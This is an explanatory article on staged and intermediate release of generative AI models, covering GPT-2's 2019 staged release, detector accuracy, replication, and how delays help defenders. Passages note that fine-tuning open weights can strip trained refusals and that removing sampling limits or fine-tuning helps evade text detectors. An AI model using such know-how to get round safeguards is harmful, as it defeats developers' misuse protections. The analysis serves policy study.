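# Staged release of generative AI models, and why intermediate release options are rarely tested in advance

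## What is a staged release, and what lies between open and closed?

In a staged release, a developer makes a generative AI model available in steps, deciding after each step how to proceed. Generative models are computer systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images, code or other material on request. The developer may first release a smaller or weaker version, or give the full version to a few chosen organisations, before widening access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the usual reason for doing this, which is that developers and those who defend against misuse can monitor uptake at each step. OpenAI, the American company that later built ChatGPT, drew wide attention to the practice in 2019, when it published the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each gave new models to selected organisations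 first, amid concern about how well those models could find exploitable flaws in software.

Most options for releasing a model lie between "open" and "closed", though people often argue about release as a choice between the two. The options in between are hard to tell apart without knowing what a developer hands over with each one.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numerical parameters that define how the model behaves. Training sets these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable code and hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many people call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developers of most of them withhold the training code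 and data.

The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company. Users send requests and receive answers through a website or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests.

The difference matters a great deal for safeguards, the measures that developers take against misuse. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to decline certain requests. Others run alongside the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older and weaker model. Users of hosted Fable 5 cannot switch the classifiers off, but someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without them. That person could also remove the trained refusals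 by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes little data and computing power compared with the original training, and most people who do it want only to fit a model to their own work. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that some developers offer fine-tuning as a hosted service, and that it can override safeguards there too, even when the user means no harm.

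A developer that hosts its model can also block a user, tighten the safeguards for everybody or shut down the service, even after release. In June 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to The New Indian Express's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, Anthropic shut off all access to both models because it could not reliably apply a rule about nationality. It later restored access.

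A developer cannot switch off published weights, because each person who downloads them has a complete working copy and can pass it on. The developer can remove the files from the sites that distribute them, and Solaiman and colleagues think this is worth doing because it limits access for people who don't yet have a copy. Existing copies still work, however, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) observe in *Untangling AI Openness* that once weights are public, a developer can neither enforce safeguards downstream nor patch the copies in circulation.

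Withdrawing hosted access stops further use of a model, but it does not fully undo the release. Users keep whatever the model has already given them, which might include a list of unpatched software flaws. A competitor can also use the model's answers to train an imitation, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic reports that it has found large-scale attempts to do this with its models.

### Solaiman's gradient

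Irene Solaiman, the first author of *Beyond Release*, works at Hugging Face, a company that distributes models for download. In an earlier paper Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the release methods of 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google described its image generator Imagen in public but kept the system to itself.
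- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps and studies its risks in the intervals, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- Hosted: people use the model through an interface that the developer controls. Midjourney, an image generator, runs through a website and the chat service Discord.
- API: outside programs can query the model and sometimes fine-tune it, while the developer tracks use and limits its volume. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in this way.
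- Downloadable: users get the weights, though the developer may withhold other components such as the training data. Solaiman's example is Meta's OPT-175B.
- Fully open: everything is public, including data and code, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project built together.

Toward the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over misuse. Solaiman also saw power concentrated at the closed end, where a few large companies decide what others may examine. Among the language models she charted, those with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open, and the larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be closed. That pattern has since weakened. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published the weights of large models, and OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b.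 *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model on a measure of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons.

The scale is useful partly because people use the word "closed" loosely. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses "closed model" for what Solaiman calls hosted access, which includes chatbots that anyone can use. In ordinary speech, "closed" can also describe a model that no one outside the developer has ever used.

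### Five choices in place of one scale

Some of Solaiman's levels, such as "hosted" and "downloadable", describe what a user receives, while "staged" describes how a release changes over time. A developer can stage a release through any of the other levels. Solaiman lists GPT-2 as staged because she sorted systems by their original method of release, but she notes that it might count as downloadable today. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, with hosted access first and the weights to follow, but somebody leaked the weights twelve days later. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice that is not on the scale. Gated access is limited to applicants who meet conditions set by the model's controller, and a developer can gate a website, an API or a download.

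A release option can be described by five choices: what the developer releases, to whom, when, on what terms, and whether it can withdraw access afterwards. An intermediate option is any combination that falls between keeping the model wholly inside the company and publishing its weights to everyone.

The first of these, what to release, already involves many decisions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) draws on a meeting of more than 40 specialists convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. It divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each of which can have its own documentation, safeguards and licence. It also distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include an interface, content filters and logs of use. A developer can therefore publish a model openly and still run a closed product on top of it.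 Nobel and colleagues, whose concern is law, count eight components, from computing hardware to human labour, each with its own degree of openness. They argue that policymakers who see a model as either open or closed will come to regard prohibition as a natural remedy when a narrower measure might work.

Of the eight components, the weights matter most for staged release, because anyone who has them can run the model and no one can recall them once they are released. But a developer can withhold the weights and still publish other components, such as test results or details of the training data, so that outsiders have something to check while access is limited.

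Release terms cover permitted uses, price and supervision. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, released the smaller models in its Qwen2 family under permissive licences and the larger ones under more restrictive ones. Anthropic keeps a record of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to investigate attacks.

The five choices also constrain one another. Once a developer publishes weights to everyone, it cannot withdraw them, whatever the licence terms. With a gated download, the developer knows who received the weights and can hold them to an agreement, but has no technical means of enforcing it. Solaiman still counts this kind of gate as a barrier, but judges it unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share material within their circles and a recipient can send the weights to somebody else.

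The table places three releases on the five choices.

| Choice | GPT-2 (2019) | ChatGPT (2022) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Weights, in four sizes, smallest first | Hosted use of a chatbot with safeguards | Hosted use of a model with strong hacking skills |
| To whom | The public, with research partners alongside | Anyone with an account, in countries that OpenAI serves | Selected companies and non-profit bodies |
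| When | Over nine months | All at once | From April, in growing groups |
| On what terms | Permissive licence | Terms of use and limits on volume | Defensive security work; free credits, then a fee |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | Yes | Yes |

### Staging by size, by capability and by recipient

GPT-2 is the standard example of staging by size. OpenAI published a small version of the model first, then larger, more capable ones. The release was gradual, but OpenAI could not undo any step, because people keep the versions they download.

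Staging by capability holds back some of what a model can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that it estimated would switch to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. It gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a version for selected biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. This kind of staging requires the developer to keep the model hosted, because a user who had the weights could remove the restrictions.

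With staging by recipient, some people get the same model earlier than others. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, at the request of the US government. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* reported a first group of 20 partners, with a wider release to follow within weeks. Developers also combine methods. Mythos 5, for example, was staged by both capability and recipient.

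Gated access may never widen, whereas a staged release at least offers the prospect of a next step. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others, and stated in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that access had still widened to about 200 groups by June, with the new groups coming from 15 countries. Access then narrowed in September, when a successor, Mythos 5.1, launched only for certain organisations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). In October, Anthropic turned the arrangement into a three-tier trusted-access programme, a standing scheme that gives vetted recipients capabilities the public version lacks.

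Whether this counts as a staged release depends on whether one follows the model or its capability. Mythos Preview itself stayed gated. Part of its capability reached the public two months later in Fable 5, and Anthropic had said from the start that its goal was general use of such models. It had made that conditional on better safeguards against the most dangerous outputs, but gave no measurable threshold or date. Solaiman's definition of staging instead requires a period fixed in advance. Outsiders can hold a developer to a timetable, but if the next step follows on schedule regardless of what the developer has learned, the release is merely slow.

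### Available and accessible

All five choices concern what a developer permits. Solaiman and colleagues argue in *Beyond Release* that permission is not enough, since a model may be available but still inaccessible in practice. They group the obstacles into resources, technical usability and utility. Utility means whether the model is useful to the person, for instance in their own language.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, illustrates how a lack of resources can limit access. Running it on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, these cost $200,000, not including servers. At the original precision, the processors cost about $300,000. Many university groups could not afford this and would not have the staff to keep the machines running. A closed chatbot with a simple interface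 requires only an account, so it may well reach far more people than an open-weight model of similar quality, including malicious people with few technical skills.

Cost is not a reliable safeguard, however. Outside companies host Llama 3.1 for anyone who will pay. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues put the price at $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $16 per million of output. Developers can also transfer some of a large model's abilities to smaller ones. The full version of DeepSeek's R1 is about as demanding to run as Llama, but the company has distilled it into versions small enough for a personal computer.

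## What happened when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld most of it. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a few lines typed by a user in the same style, often coherently, for a page or more.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). GPT-2 was unreliable for these purposes. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and it could do badly on technical subjects. But OpenAI's staff had already fine-tuned it on Amazon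 reviews, after which it could write new ones with a chosen star rating and product category.

OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, about 8% of the full model's total. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. In its February post, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it did not yet describe the release as the first of several steps. It introduced the phrase "staged release" in May, when it put out the next size. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the company's earlier stance.

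| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Share of full size | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A first report on the release, and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | An updated report and a stronger detector |

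OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower counts for the same models, such as 117 million for the smallest.

### What OpenAI did between the stages

OpenAI published the fullest account of the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, in August 2019 and updated it that November.

In May, OpenAI began sharing the two unreleased sizes of GPT-2 with outside researchers under an agreement that ruled out commercial use. In August, it named four partner institutions. Cornell University studied whether people believe text that GPT-2 writes, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether fine-tuning makes GPT-2's text harder to detect, and the University of Oregon developed tests for bias.

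OpenAI searched online forums for signs of misuse, built programs to detect GPT-2's output and talked to other developers of similar models. It also published about 250,000 samples of text for each model size and sampling method. Some came from versions that were not yet available to download, so outsiders could study the larger models' writing without the weights.

### How convincing the text was

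Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell showed readers fake news stories written by GPT-2 and asked whether they were credible. To imitate a real disinformation operation, a person generated samples and chose which ones readers saw. According to OpenAI's report, readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

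Because a person chose the stories, these figures measure what GPT-2 could do with a human editor. That seems a fair model of how a propaganda office would work, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a spammer sent out everything the model wrote. Quality varied a good deal even among the selected stories, and one from the 774-million-parameter version scored higher than both the real article and the sample from the full model.

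Cornell later ran another survey, in which people rated the credibility of text from each model size out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI considered the last increase small and said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each. Automatic detectors had low accuracy on this material, though the researchers thought the tools could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. It is unclear from this work whether an extremist group would gain much from such a model, since these groups can also write their own material.

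### How well software could detect it

OpenAI's simple detector was a standard statistical classifier that looked at which words and pairs of words appeared in a text. Its accuracy fell as the models got better at writing, from 88% on text from the smallest model to 74% on text from the largest. Guessing would be right half the time.

The result also depended on how the user ran GPT-2. When OpenAI restricted the model to its 40 most likely words at each step, the same detector reached 97% accuracy on the smallest version and 93% on the largest. The company had used a restriction of this kind for the samples in its February announcement, so the text that first drew public attention was comparatively easy to detect. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could remove the restriction, but the text would probably be less coherent.

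By November OpenAI had built a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing model for analysing text. It detected about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2. OpenAI thought that, at this accuracy, the detector still had to be combined with human judgement and other information, such as data on the account that posted the text. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

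A detection accuracy of 95% is too low when people write most of the posts. Suppose people write a million posts on a website and a machine writes 1,000. A detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would flag 950 of the machine's posts and 50,000 posts by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would still flag about one post by a person for every machine-written one. At 99.99%, it would flag about 100 posts by people, and most of the posts it flagged would be machine-written.

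OpenAI reported in its August post that fine-tuning made detection even harder. When it published its RoBERTa detector to help other researchers, it acknowledged that people could also use the tool to practise evading detection.

### What the monitoring found

OpenAI could not see what anyone did with a downloaded copy of GPT-2, so it looked for misuse mainly in what people said and shared in public. It grouped possible misusers by skill and resources: people with little of either, people with moderate programming ability, and skilled, well-funded groups such as those working for governments.

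*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports discussion of misuse on public forums but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by the May release. Participants showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no sign that they had the means or plans to misuse the model. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement. The company cautioned that it could not easily observe state-level groups, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

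OpenAI also found harmless and useful applications, including programs that complete computer code, correct grammar and help to answer medical questions. These were a reason to publish the 774-million-parameter version in August. The delay also had a drawback, because people could have built better versions of such tools on the full model.

OpenAI could directly track the use of models it later hosted on its own servers. In a later account of language-model misuse, it claimed that its approach had allowed it to measure and reduce harms better than a more hands-off one would have. It couldn't track the use of GPT-2 in this way, so a quiet forum was about the best evidence it could hope for.

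### Other people built the same model

OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce its results. It expected its release strategy to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give researchers more time to discuss the implications. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large.

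Several other developers also limited their releases. Hugging Face chose not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. This is some evidence that OpenAI's example influenced others, though each may have had its own reasons.

Connor Leahy, a student, nearly ended the delay in early summer. Using free computing from a Google research programme, he trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it on 1 July. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes a model he had already published, which was slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million version. He explained his reasons at length and asked people to change his mind. OpenAI staff spoke with him for an hour without persuading him, but he gave up the plan after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit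 that studies risks from advanced AI. Leahy now thought that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers should by then be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns.

His model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. In an *Addendum* he compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and partly because publishing it would have undermined his message. His decision is therefore some evidence about whether researchers will cooperate, but it probably prevented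 very little harm.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had published a full-size replication of GPT-2 by 29 August, days after OpenAI released the 774-million version and more than two months before it released the full model. *OpenGPT-2* puts the value of the computing, which Google provided free, at about $50,000. The students had no previous experience with language models. They collected their own training data by following OpenAI's published description, and their model reached perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They say they tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with questions, without success.

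The Brown team adapted the code of Grover, a fake-news generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover was also a partial release, since its developers had published their code but limited access to the largest version of the model. The published code made it easier to get around OpenAI's restriction, and OpenAI had no control over its release.

AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, takes the Brown project as proof that a malicious person with enough skill and computing power could have replicated GPT-2 before the full release. That seems right, but it applies to some misusers more than others. A government could easily have spent $50,000 on a replication. The people OpenAI saw discussing misuse on forums probably could not have trained a model at all, so the delay may have constrained them until somebody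 more capable published a copy, which any one of several groups had been able to do for months.

### Did withholding the model hurt defenders?

Gokaslan and Cohen said they also published because they considered large language models the best available tools for recognising machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy slowed research into countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

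In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), who developed Grover, tested how well detectors could distinguish its articles from news written by people. With a moderate amount of training data, the best other detectors reached 73% accuracy, while Grover itself reached 92% when they turned it into a detector. The researchers concluded that releasing strong generators to the public is important for defence.

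Rowan Zellers developed the case for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the immediate danger was small, because a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep the articles on message. The largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. Defenders needed to study the strongest attack available. Zellers considered letting researchers query the model without seeing its weights, but expected this would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research.

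Zellers's team were the main advocates of release as a means of defence, but they used gated access for their strongest model. They published the smaller versions of Grover and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams, after checking the details of everyone who applied. Zellers was unhappy with the arrangement, which took a lot of time and followed rules his group had invented on its own.

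OpenAI's later work on detection weakens the Grover team's argument a little. RoBERTa cannot write articles as Grover or GPT-2 can, yet it detected GPT-2's text well. The comparison is loose because the two teams tested their detectors on different material. Training on output from the larger models helped OpenAI, which had published samples of that output in May. The samples may have given outsiders much of what they needed for ordinary detection work. They were less useful for studying how an attacker might fine-tune GPT-2 to escape detection, because that requires the model itself. The partners in Texas could do this research under their agreement, while other researchers had to wait or train their own copy.

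### The charge of publicity

Some researchers dismissed the February announcement as a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, saw no evidence that GPT-2 could pose the threats OpenAI described. Zellers pointed out that OpenAI had shown journalists a demonstration of the full model, while researchers who wanted to work on defences got only the small one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention behind a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

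Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered in MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body that OpenAI belonged to, also called the release a useful experiment because it had got researchers to debate the details. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had achieved little for a model that was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent for later ones.

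Neither Clark's answer nor anything else on record settles what OpenAI's motives were, but his answer changes what the release should be judged on. A rehearsal can be worth holding even if the model is harmless, though the harm that OpenAI described in February is then no longer the main justification for the delay. OpenAI also recorded a drawback of the publicity, which it believed had prompted people on the forums to talk about misuse.

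### Could any finding have stopped the next stage?

In its May update, OpenAI listed the factors it had considered before publishing the 355-million-parameter version. These included how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others might replicate the model, any evidence of misuse, the demand for beneficial uses and the views of experts. OpenAI did not say how it weighed these factors, or what result on any of them would have led it to wait.

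OpenAI came closest to a stopping rule in August, when it said it planned to publish the full model "in a few months" but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. OpenAI told outsiders what kind of evidence mattered, but not how much misuse, or how bad a finding, would be enough.

Several findings were unfavourable. Readers believed many of the fake stories, fine-tuning for extremist propaganda worked, and no detector came near the accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary. In August, OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model and wrote in the same post that the research on credibility had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

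In August OpenAI presented the difficulty of detecting GPT-2's text as one of the problems with models of this kind, and in November it published the full weights partly to help people detect the model's output. Both positions are reasonable, but together they mean that a poor result on detection could be a reason to wait or a reason to publish, and OpenAI had not said in advance which it would be.

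The credibility scores look more like a real test. If a small increase, from 6.72 to 6.91, made OpenAI more willing to publish, a large one should have made it less willing. But OpenAI was comparing the new model with one that was already public. The previous increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, was more than three times as large, and OpenAI published these scores after it had released the model that scored 6.72. If a developer always compares a new version with the last one, many small increases can also add up to a large one.

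By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had continued with its original plan to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, withholding the full model could have protected people from very little, and publishing it was easy to defend. But wanting to demonstrate the whole process also gave OpenAI a reason to release the full model. OpenAI never had to stop, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have done so if the evidence had been worse.

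### Why the absence of misuse settles so little

OpenAI reported in November, on the day it released the full model, that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Until then, only its three smaller versions and other people's copies had been public. Staged release always requires developers to infer the risks of a stronger model from the use of a weaker one. This works if misuse grows gradually with capability, so that early signs appear at the smaller sizes. If a model becomes useful to criminals only above a certain level of capability, releasing smaller versions won't reveal that risk.

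At least three explanations could account for why OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2. The model may never have been much use to spammers and propagandists, who could already get text written cheaply. The delay may have prevented misuse by keeping the model from careless or malicious people while others prepared. Or some misuse may have occurred where OpenAI could not see it.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty plain. To compare two explanations, one multiplies the odds between them by the ratio

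P(no misuse seen | the delay worked) / P(no misuse seen | the delay was unnecessary).

Both explanations make quiet forums likely, so seeing them barely changes the odds between the two. People who thought in February that the delay was sensible, or that it was pointless, could still think so in November. The monitoring was evidence against the fear that amateurs would misuse GPT-2 openly and on a large scale as soon as they had a version of it.

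A better way to tell the explanations apart would be to look at what had changed by November. If the delay helped by giving people time to prepare, there should be identifiable preparations. OpenAI had a detector that it considered inadequate on its own, and some research from its partners. Researchers were also discussing more widely when to publish, and the public may have become more aware of machine-written text. These changes had some value, but nobody showed that they would have stopped an attack that could have succeeded in February.

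In 2024 the software developer Simon Willison reported that anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20, on a server with eight specialised processors (*Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Clark, who by then worked at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). He compared it to trading in a financial market, where people may be right about what is coming but are unlikely to get the timing right. He saw a serious problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policy. Willison notes that Clark still agreed with the February post's call for governments to monitor the effects and capabilities of AI more systematically.

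## How is a delay meant to reduce harm, and does it?

A delay before wider release can reduce harm in three ways. The developer can learn from early users and then change or cancel the next step. Defenders and the public can prepare for what the model will make possible. Any harm from wide access also starts later. Solaiman wrote about staging mainly as a way to learn, whereas Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 mainly so that defenders could prepare. These benefits require different conditions, so a delay can achieve one and fail at the others.

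### Learning from each stage

Learning from early use reduces harm only if that use reveals problems and the developer can see them and still act on them. With GPT-2, OpenAI saw little of what people did with their copies and could not take any copy back.

Meta had better conditions for learning when it put Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on a public website in November 2022. Users soon showed that Galactica could write false science in a confident, scholarly style, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days. Anyone could try the demo, its failures were easy to recognise and share, and Meta could switch it off because it ran the website. This was not a staged release, and a few weeks of testing with invited scientists might have revealed the same errors more quietly. But it shows how quickly a developer can learn about faults that users notice and complain about.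 Deliberate misuse is harder to learn about, because someone who uses a model to break into a bank will try to hide it.

Some effects also take longer to appear than a developer is willing to wait. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. She thinks it is infeasible to wait for long-term evidence about powerful, high-risk systems.

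### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a stage ends without a single known incident. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an idea of how reassuring that is. If every use of the model has the same probability p of causing an incident, and the uses are independent of one another, then the probability of seeing no incident in n uses is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of p that makes this expression equal 5%. That value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n uses without an incident, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

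With 10,000 clean sessions, the upper limit is 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions. A popular chatbot might have 100 million sessions a day, so that limit would allow 30,000 incidents a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 clean sessions are too few to rule out 30,000. Whether this matters depends on what counts as an incident. A service could survive 30,000 rude answers a day, but not 30,000 answers that give real help to people attacking hospitals. To lower the limit to one incident a day, the developer would need 300 million clean sessions, or three days of public use.

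Even these figures are too optimistic for a restricted release. The rule assumes that the developer notices every incident. If the developer notices only one in ten, the limit is ten times as high, or 300,000 incidents a day. The rule also assumes that uses are independent, but 10,000 sessions might come from 50 organisations whose staff do similar work under similar rules. If misuse depends mostly on which organisation has the model, the developer has closer to 50 observations than 10,000, and the limit is about 6% of organisations.

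The biggest problem is that the developer chose the early recipients for their good faith. If one session in 1,000 would be malicious after a public release, and vetting keeps out everyone who would misuse the model, the vetted recipients will produce only clean sessions. After 10,000 of them, the rule gives a limit of 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the true public rate. After 100,000, the limit is 3 in 100,000, more than 30 times too low. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but moves it further from the public rate, because the data describe a different group of people. *Beyond the Binary* similarly warns against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far as evidence of safety.

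Vetted recipients can still teach a developer a good deal, such as what the model can do in skilled hands and where defenders get stuck. Within weeks of giving Mythos Preview to its partners, Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and fixing software flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of security work. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed. Anthropic clearly changed its programme because of what it learned from this early stage, but the experience shows almost nothing about what criminals would do with the same model.

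### Postponing harm

Of the ways a delay can reduce harm, postponement requires the least from other people. If public access to a model would lead to $10 million of extra fraud a month, a four-month delay prevents $40 million of fraud, even if nobody learns or prepares anything in that time. The only requirement is that the restriction holds. Stability AI's restriction on the weights of Stable Diffusion lasted twelve days before the weights leaked.

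A delay postpones a model's benefits as well as its harms, so postponement alone cannot justify a temporary delay. If the model would do more harm than good in every month of public use, the case for waiting is as strong after four months as it was at the start, and the developer should never release it. If it would do more good than harm, the same reasoning is against any delay at all. To justify a temporary delay, something has to improve in the meantime, such as the model's safeguards, the software that attackers would target or the developer's knowledge of the risks.

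The benefit of a delay also depends on whether the harm is continuous or happens once. Fraud is continuous, so each month of delay avoids a month of extra fraud. If attackers are waiting to exploit one flaw in a hospital's records system, a four-month delay postpones the attack by four months, but prevents it only if somebody fixes the flaw in that time.

### Preparation and the effective delay

Preparation works if defenders know what is coming, have the means to act, and finish before attackers get the capability. How long they have is not entirely up to the developer. A rival may release a similar model, or somebody may leak or steal the original. People have reportedly already used Mythos Preview without authorisation. The time that defenders really get is the effective delay:

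effective delay = the shorter of (planned hold) and (time until an equivalent is available).

Suppose a developer plans to restrict a model for six months while defenders use it to find and fix flaws in important software, and defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. After t months, they have fixed a share of 1 − 0.85ᵗ, which is 62% after six months. If a comparable open-weight model appears after four months, attackers can use it to look for the remaining flaws when defenders have fixed only 48%.

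In this example, the early months of a delay help the most. Defenders fix 15 of every 100 original flaws in the first month but fewer than seven in the sixth, and they would need over 14 months to fix 90%. A short delay can therefore help a fair amount if defenders begin at once, and more if they start with the most dangerous flaws. If they spend the first three months arranging contracts and hiring staff, the delay may achieve very little.

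The delay accounts for only part of the 48%. Defenders were fixing flaws before they had the model, and they would continue after a public release, perhaps faster, because many more of them could use it. The delay helps by letting them fix some flaws before attackers have the same tool.

### How long until others catch up?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Epoch expected the gap to close quickly. In 2026 Epoch put the lag at about four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

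Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April 2026. If AISI's estimate applied to this model, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November. A planned one-year hold would then have been effective for seven months at most.

This is only a rough guide. Such estimates compare test scores, and a model can match another's scores without being as useful in a real attack, particularly if its developer trained it with those tests in mind. A gap measured on past models may not hold for an unusually large advance, or for a model whose developer has kept its methods secret. Open-weight models are also only one way a capability can spread. A closed rival might appear before an open-weight one, though it might give attackers very little if its safeguards are strong.

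Anthropic's own forecast, made on 2 June, was longer. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so by some time between December 2026 and June 2027. But the delay effectively ends when the first such model without adequate safeguards appears, which could happen well before many companies have models of this class.

Defenders can also gain time before the restricted release begins. According to Anthropic (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws by the day the company announced it.

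### Preparing for more than software flaws

Software patches can be counted, but most other preparation is harder to measure. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced models, so society also needs ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. A hospital, for example, could defend against cyberattacks by updating its software and remedy the damage by restoring patients' records from backups.

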